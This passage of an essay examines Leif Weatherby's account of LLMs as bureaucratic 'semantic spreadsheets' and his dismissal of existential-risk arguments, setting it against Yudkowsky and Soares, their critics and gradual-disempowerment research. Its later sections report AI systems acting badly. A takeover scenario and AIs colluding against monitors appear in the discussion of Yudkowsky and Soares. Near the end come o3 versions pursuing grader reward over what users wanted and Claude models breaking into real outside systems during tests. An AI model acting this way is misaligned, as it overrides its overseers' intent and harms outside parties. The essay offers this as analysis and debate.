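In the Vanderbilt case, however, people were angry once they learned that a machine had drafted the message. Nobody complained that it was badly written, so the author's absence mattered a good deal to them.

Wouter Haverals presented a similar finding at the New York conference. He and Meredith Martin asked people to compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, with AI versions. Recht reports that participants preferred the AI version 55% of the time when they didn't know who had written what, and 48% of the time when the labels were correct. When the researchers swapped the labels, participants chose the AI version, which they now believed was human, 62% of the time. LLMs that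 took the same survey also favoured whichever text was labelled human. Recht found all this predictable and thinks survey experiments are a very limited way to learn about people.

Weatherby can accept the result, since he claims only that a text doesn't need an author's intention to count as language. But a condolence message is also supposed to show that somebody cares, and a theory that sets intention aside doesn't easily explain why the office had to apologize.

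### The semantic spreadsheet

By May 2025 Weatherby had moved from writing about university boilerplate to writing about government. In *Our Spreadsheet Overlords*, he describes the spreadsheet he keeps of his department's majors and minors. Excel can store their names and email addresses but can't do mathematics with them, and a person has to interpret them. Companies have the reverse problem when someone must turn a quarter's sales figures into a sentence about cutting distribution in the Northeast. Weatherby calls an LLM a "semantic spreadsheet" because it can translate words into data and data into words.

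He thinks this matters because officials have always moved between figures and memos. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote of an "avalanche of printed numbers" in the 1820s and 1830s, when governments began to collect far more data. Computers later helped officials process the numbers, but not explain what they meant. LLMs now explain the numbers, or at least give "the illusion" of doing so.

The phrase fits the job LLMs do, but it is a poor description of the machine. A spreadsheet formula gives the same answer every time, while an LLM may not, and it can sound just as confident when it is wrong. Weatherby himself notes that LLMs lack the consistency people expect from computers.

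### DOGE, Palantir and the list of Marxists

His main example was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project to cut the US government. Weatherby called DOGE the clearest demonstration so far that AI is "a bureaucratic wolf" dressed up as innovation.

Some of what he describes was already happening. DOGE had gained access to federal departments and their databases, and said it wanted to introduce AI agents. The White House had demanded an end to "information silos" between agencies. DOGE and Palantir, a data-analysis company, had held a "hackathon" to build a single programming interface for the tax authority's records, so that other software could query them all in the same way.

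The rest is his interpretation. He believed the interface would become a template for querying all information about citizens, and that its point was to let someone type, "Make me a list of all citizens who are Marxists". In the prompt he imagines, the user also tells the system to cut off their payments and tell the immigration authorities where they are. Weatherby cites no official who proposed this.

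Tax records don't show who is a Marxist, so a model would have to infer it from donations, employers or other data, and many inferences would be wrong. Stopping payments and sending immigration officers require legal authority and access to the right systems, with or without an LLM. In April 2025, for example, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that immigration officers could request some taxpayers' addresses, an arrangement that didn't depend on a chatbot.

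Weatherby's fear can survive this objection in a form he doesn't spell out. A purge by paperwork used to need many clerks, who could refuse, delay or leak. If software does the reading and sorting, fewer people can resist. Some existential-risk researchers worry about a broader version of this, which they call gradual disempowerment.

Agencies have since pursued duller projects, several of which Ascher (2026) lists in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. In 2025, DOGE proposed using an LLM to rescind half of all federal regulations. The Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. The Treasury reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, and other agencies are developing tools to sort public comments.

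These jobs fit the phrase "semantic spreadsheet", since thousands of comments go in and a table and a draft reply come out. None of them selects citizens for punishment, but Ascher covers only rulemaking, not tax or immigration enforcement. Several of the examples are proposals or agencies' own reports, which provide little evidence of how well the tools work.

Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, is less alarmed than Weatherby. He compares an LLM to a diligent junior employee whose work a manager must check, and says agencies shouldn't use one where checking would take as much effort as doing the job. Sorting comments may be such a case, because officials can't easily know what a summary left out without reading all the comments. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. Ascher also fears that officials will approve an LLM's work without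 checking it, but he points out that every hierarchical workplace already has some version of this problem.

In Theory of Computing Report's *The Poetics of Bureaucracy* (2026), Recht summarizes an argument that the anthropologist Lily Chumley made at the New York conference. She argued that employees using a chat window feel they are talking to a helpful colleague, while the window conceals that each exchange depends on a contract between their employer and a very large company. Weatherby's essay concentrates on who controls the bureaucracy, but Chumley's point suggests that he should also ask who rents it the software.

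### Measurements that turn into things

In June 2026 Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht called "the automation of reification" the biggest problem with AI today. Reification means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. Their historical example in The Ideas Letter is IQ. Early psychometricians gave people many tests, used a statistical method to reduce the correlations between their scores to one number, and concluded that they had found intelligence. But the method will produce a number from any data, including data on oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

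They aim this criticism mainly at interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside AI models, because researchers don't agree on what the "internal representations" are or how to find them. Here Weatherby differs from Barnes, one of his friendlier readers, who wants nobody to trust an LLM's analysis until people can see inside the model and audit its reasoning. Weatherby doubts that interpretability researchers understand what they are looking at.

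The criticism also applies to his own project, since using a model's probabilities to measure "ideology" could be another case of mistaking a number for a thing. Maxim Raginsky, an engineer who gave a closing talk at the New York conference, made a related objection in *Artificial Intelligence, Interactive Measurements, and Assemblage Theory*, a post on his blog realizable. He warned that structuralism tempts people to speak of "the culture" as a closed, self-regulating whole. He would rather study datasets, users, companies and rules as separate parts that people can detach and recombine. Weatherby could reply that he offers the patterns in a model as hypotheses about a culture for historians and sociologists to test. That would be a more modest claim than the word "quantitatively" suggested in 2023.

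### Office work and deskilling

Weatherby's prediction about labour has been fairly steady. In April 2023 he warned in Jacobin of "mass cognitive deskilling", comparable to what factories did to physical work. He thought software might stop being a reliable source of jobs and that AI could blur the line between workers and managers, but he wrote that automation is always partial. In 2025 he told Manley that LLMs were primarily tools in "a pretty ho-hum story" about the "proletarianization of intellectual labor". He means that professionals will lose control over their work, as craftsmen did when factory owners divided a craft into simple tasks.

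Predicting deskilling is different from predicting unemployment. A translator who now corrects machine drafts at a lower rate of pay still has a job, so employment figures wouldn't show the change. Testing Weatherby's claim would require tracking workers' pay, discretion and ability to work without the tool. He doesn't offer such figures. Ascher raises the same worry about government staff, quoting the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

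The book also predicts that the amount of text will grow. Deontologistics compares this with email, which made messages easy to send and now takes up a good part of many working days. One employee may use an LLM to expand a short summary into a long report, and the recipient may use another LLM to turn it back into a summary. Someone still needs the skill to notice when the two summaries differ.

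Weatherby wants to bring back rhetoric, the study of how language persuades. People would learn how their prompts shape a model's output and how the model's phrasing influences them. Barnes wants the CIA to make this a core part of analysts' training, alongside checking sources.

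## How does he attack existential-risk arguments, and how might their defenders answer?

Weatherby has said little about extinction, mostly in a few sentences of the June 2025 interview with Manley. He says there that boosters and doomers are trying to work out how people can survive "an event that is not occurring: the emergence of superintelligence". He calls the scenario "very weak science fiction" and its justification "utterly incorrect mathematics", and says this kind of thinking makes people devalue the lives of those alive today. In a related charge in November 2023, he wrote that both sides of a fight over OpenAI's leadership believed AGI was close, and presented the episode as a case of fantasy driving the technology industry.

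He doesn't argue for any of this at length. The people he criticizes give fuller arguments, so it helps to begin with those.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue

Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case for existential risk in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define intelligence as skill at predicting what will happen and at steering events toward some result. They avoid the term AGI because people disagree so much about what it means, a complaint that fits Weatherby's own critique.

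They expect companies to build a superintelligence eventually, because some executives say they intend to, the profits would be huge, AI could take over much of the research, and it is physically possible. This worries them because developers "grow" a model through training instead of designing it, and nobody can tell from its billions of numbers how it will behave, any more than parents can read a child's character in its DNA.

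Yudkowsky and Soares think that training any system to succeed will give it goals, in the sense that it will behave as if it wanted something, and that these goals will differ from the ones its developers had in mind. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their example of the chess engine Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wanted to win. Evolution favoured ancestors who survived and had children, but it also left their descendants with a craving for ice cream. A model that developers reward for being helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that merely went along with helpfulness during training. They argue that a world full of flourishing people probably wouldn't be the most efficient way for a superintelligence to get what it was pursuing, and that it would win the resulting conflict.

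Critics dispute almost every step of the argument. Kraus, a journalist, thinks the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned superintelligence would win, or what people will do before one exists. AI companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can stop the process, run tests and change the set-up. In the takeover the book imagines, the AI also has to steal a copy of itself and get into biology laboratories, and people can guard against both. Other AI systems could check its messages for signs of plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those systems might collude with it, since nobody will know how to align them either.

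The most damaging objection comes from Collier, a self-described rationalist who shares the worry. The book says that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review, Collier replies that this holds only if AI leaps quickly from below human level to far above it, because otherwise researchers can learn from the failures of slightly weaker systems. The book's introduction gives this leap two sentences, though Yudkowsky has answered that his argument doesn't need it. Collier also notes that in 2006 Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien goals, when he assumed that programmers would write it by hand. So the conclusion can't depend much on the fact that developers now grow their models.

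Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends and later starts a pandemic. Its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus called this implausible in December 2025. Eleven months later, AI helped to prove the hypothesis. By then, AI companies had spent the summer reporting break-ins by their own systems, and OpenAI had twice paused some of its training. A wrong detail in a story doesn't refute the argument behind it, but Kraus seems to have been right that people would notice.

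### Which mathematics is wrong?

Weatherby doesn't tell Manley which mathematics he has in mind, and the answer isn't in accounts of *Language Machines*. Kirschenbaum goes through the book chapter by chapter without mentioning any such mathematics. REINCANTAMENTO, in *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need*, reports Weatherby's complaint that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), shares a "sentimental semantics" with Chomsky and Bender, but that complaint is about where meaning comes from.

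His essays on election forecasting come closest to an explanation. In *"Stats Bros" Are Sucking the Life Out of Politics*, Weatherby (2023) attacks Nate Silver and other Bayesians, who express beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. Silver had defined a starting belief, or "prior", as the odds at which someone would place a bet. Weatherby calls this "casino cognitivism" because it reduces thinking to gambling.

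In August 2024 he and Recht published *The Bookmaker*, a review of Silver's *On the Edge*, in The Point. They explain expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, using a bet that pays $500 if Donald Trump wins the 2016 election and costs $100 if he loses. At a 2% chance of a Trump win the bet is worth minus $88, and at Silver's 29% it is worth plus $74. They object that putting a number on an unknowable future makes it feel known, though they don't dispute the arithmetic.

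Neither essay finds an error in an argument about extinction. The review does reject the idea that LLMs "will become sentient and kill us like in The Terminator", and correctly says that no scientific consensus supports it. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require AI to be sentient.

A stronger version of the objection, constructed here on Weatherby's behalf, could start with two people who agree that some piece of news is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it would be otherwise. Bayes's rule tells each of them to multiply their odds of catastrophe by three. Someone who began at 1 in 1,000 ends at about 0.3%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 75%. Both have applied the rule correctly, but their answers depend mostly on their starting estimates. The same would be true of Yudkowsky's figure when he told Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying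 at the hands of AI.

This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of doom. But the objection is to the inputs, so "incorrect mathematics" is the wrong name for it. It also does little to weaken a book that argues about causes and spends little time on forecasts. People can judge a danger serious without calculating its probability, as Weatherby does when he writes at the end of his 2023 essay that the American right is running a campaign that "will destroy our democracy and probably our species".

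### Where the idea came from

The charge of science fiction is partly about where existential-risk arguments come from. In Jacobin's *OpenAI* (2023), Weatherby introduces Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, through her connection to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which he accuses of perpetuating "pseudoscience fiction ideology". Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, adds a psychological explanation. He says rationalists had thought about rogue AI for so long that when anything suddenly seemed possible, they took it as proof that they had been right and came to see themselves as potential saviours of humanity.

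The argument could be sound even if both accounts are accurate. The accounts also start the history too late. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics and one of the thinkers in a history Weatherby is writing, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, since they might not be able to interfere once it was running. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He did cite a novel, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which gives some support to Weatherby's point about fiction.

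The worry isn't limited to one movement now either. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalls the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which received more than 30,000 signatures, though anybody could sign. It also mentions the "godfathers" of AI who travelled the world warning of extinction, chiefly Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks they are wrong, so the question can't be settled by appealing to eminent researchers.

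"Weak science fiction" describes the story of Sable better than it describes the argument. In the story, Sable invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with solar panels. Collier mocks the factories as an old favourite of Yudkowsky's, and Kraus suspects that inventing them would be hard for a system only moderately smarter than people. Without them, a takeover would probably take longer and give people more chances to stop it, which is a reason to be less certain than the book's title implies.

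### Does it devalue people alive now?

Weatherby gives Manley no example of this and says only that others have widely commented on it. The obvious candidate is a calculation Bostrom published in 2013. Suppose 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as rescuing a million people today. Anyone who took this literally would have little reason to spend money on fighting malaria.

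In The Point, Weatherby and Recht discuss Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud, who did take such reasoning literally. He applied expected value to everything from Shakespeare to his own prison sentence, and he also funded work on AI risk. They complain that Silver mostly treats Bankman-Fried as someone who did the calculation badly.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not need this arithmetic, because the 8.3 billion people in their argument are already alive. Someone who cares only about people living now has just as much reason to fear a machine that would kill them all.

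Their proposal is more open to the charge. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring, though companies use tens of thousands in a large training run. According to Collier, more mainstream safety organizations think such policies would wreck the global economy. That would harm people alive now, and whether the danger justifies the harm depends on the premises that she and Kraus dispute.

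### Reckless models or reckless companies?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that superintelligence isn't occurring now, and they say no current system worries them. Weatherby's charge therefore counts against them only if he means that superintelligence won't occur, or won't for so long that preparing is pointless. His reason is that an LLM is a different kind of thing from a mind. But a tiger doesn't need a human-like mind to be dangerous, and neither would a capable system with badly directed goals.

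Weatherby could draw a better reply from his view of LLMs as records of human culture, and Collier makes that reply independently. Because models learn from human text, their motives should be recognizable when they go wrong. Chatbots that flatter people into dependency do so for the ordinary commercial reason that flattery keeps users coming back.

Reinforcement learning complicates this, because models trained with it don't learn only from text. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward. This looks like a mild case of what Yudkowsky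 and Soares predicted, a goal that training encouraged and nobody chose. The goal isn't very alien, though, since students also write essays to suit their examiners.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

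The two documents show that capable systems can act on aims their developers didn't intend, or pursue an assigned task past the point where they should have stopped. Neither shows that a superintelligence exists or that AI will cause extinction.

Weatherby has not replied to this evidence. He could say that these are failures of firms and their products, because somebody left a test connected to the internet and somebody else built a grader and rewarded a model for getting high scores from it. He describes an earlier failure in much this way in the interview with Manley. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to deny the Holocaust within hours of its release, and he thinks this is why companies don't let their models learn from conversations as they go. Newport also blames "reckless experiments", and thinks the laboratories could avoid the harm by concentrating on useful products and following common-sense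 safety procedures. Newport doubts that they will, given their commitment to superintelligence, so he wants outside intervention.

This reply is right about who is responsible, but the company's carelessness doesn't explain why the models carried on despite evidence that the systems were real. A misconfigured test doesn't have to end in a break-in. Somebody still has to find out why this one did, and alignment researchers work on that kind of question.

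### Did profit win at OpenAI?

If firms are the problem, it matters what they do when safety costs them money. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned five days later. Writing in Jacobin, Weatherby described a fight between Altman and Ilya Sutskever, who was in charge of alignment, but he thought both men believed in the same thing. The day before the board fired him, Altman said he had seen OpenAI's scientists push back "the veil of ignorance" four times. Sutskever led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and reportedly burned an effigy of an unaligned AGI. Toner lost her board seat, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined the board.

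Weatherby concluded that "in a fight about profit versus safety, profit won", but immediately asked, "Or maybe safety did?", because OpenAI still said its purpose was to save humanity from the technology it was inventing.

Later accounts make the episode look less like a contest between profit and safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since accused Altman of misleading the board. Three years of progress have also made the shared belief that AGI was close look less like a fantasy, although there is no agreement on what would count as AGI.

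The events of 2026 don't settle who won either. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs its frontier training without live internet access. The claim that "profit won" gives no reason to expect these measures, but the pause was short, and a company has commercial reasons to keep its models under control.

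On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), reports that the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The case fits Weatherby's argument well if the researchers are right, but if OpenAI is right, it is a dispute about confidential information.

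### A rival to existential-risk concern, or a route to it?

Weatherby's alternative is political economy, the study of who owns a technology and what it does to labour and the state. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, also starts from political economy but ends up worried about extinction. His cover story "Can Humanity Survive AI?" appeared in *Jacobin* in early 2024, a few months after Weatherby's essay on OpenAI. Lovely argues that an obedient AGI would be the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages and no union, so firms will keep building toward it even though their own leaders admit it could wipe out humanity. Companies already persist with dangerous products that the public wants them to drop. When friends on the left tell Lovely that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, he isn't reassured. He thinks the left is giving up its chance to shape the technology by not taking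 it seriously.

Weatherby takes the danger seriously but locates it in the people in charge. In *Our Spreadsheet Overlords* he argues that the "pretense of handing that control over to the machines" hides a human political act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about what happens if control really does pass to machines.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, cultures need people to make things and pass them on, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this dependence by replacing people in one role after another, each time for an ordinary reason such as cost. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, as with some oil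 states. A loss in one area also makes others more likely, because money buys political influence and pays for culture. People could end up permanently unable to take back control without any machine plotting or seizing power, and this counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

Much of this could come from Weatherby's own essays on bureaucracy and deskilling. The two accounts differ over labour. In the Marxist account he draws on, workers who have lost control of their work keep some power because employers still need them and they can strike. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, employers no longer need them. Weatherby wrote in 2023 that automation is always partial. If that stays true, workers and officials will keep some leverage, and the process should stall. Otherwise, his political economy leads by a less dramatic route to something very like the outcome he calls science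 fiction.

Kulveit and colleagues support their claim with argument rather than measurement, and governments could interrupt the process they describe by taxing AI companies or keeping people in particular jobs. Weatherby could also object that "humanity" is the wrong unit, though this reply too is constructed on his behalf. On this view, most people would lose influence to the few who own the machines long before people in general lost it to the machines themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that and add that the owners may not keep control for long, since competition would push them to delegate their own decisions as well.

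So Weatherby's approach leads toward the argument for this slower kind of existential risk more than it competes with it. He still disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, including about what to do with a very large model. Weatherby wants people to treat these systems as scientific objects first and commercial products second. He told Manley that testing their limits properly would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that universities would have to do most of the work. If that work meant building ever more capable models, Yudkowsky and Soares would want to shut it down, whoever owned it.
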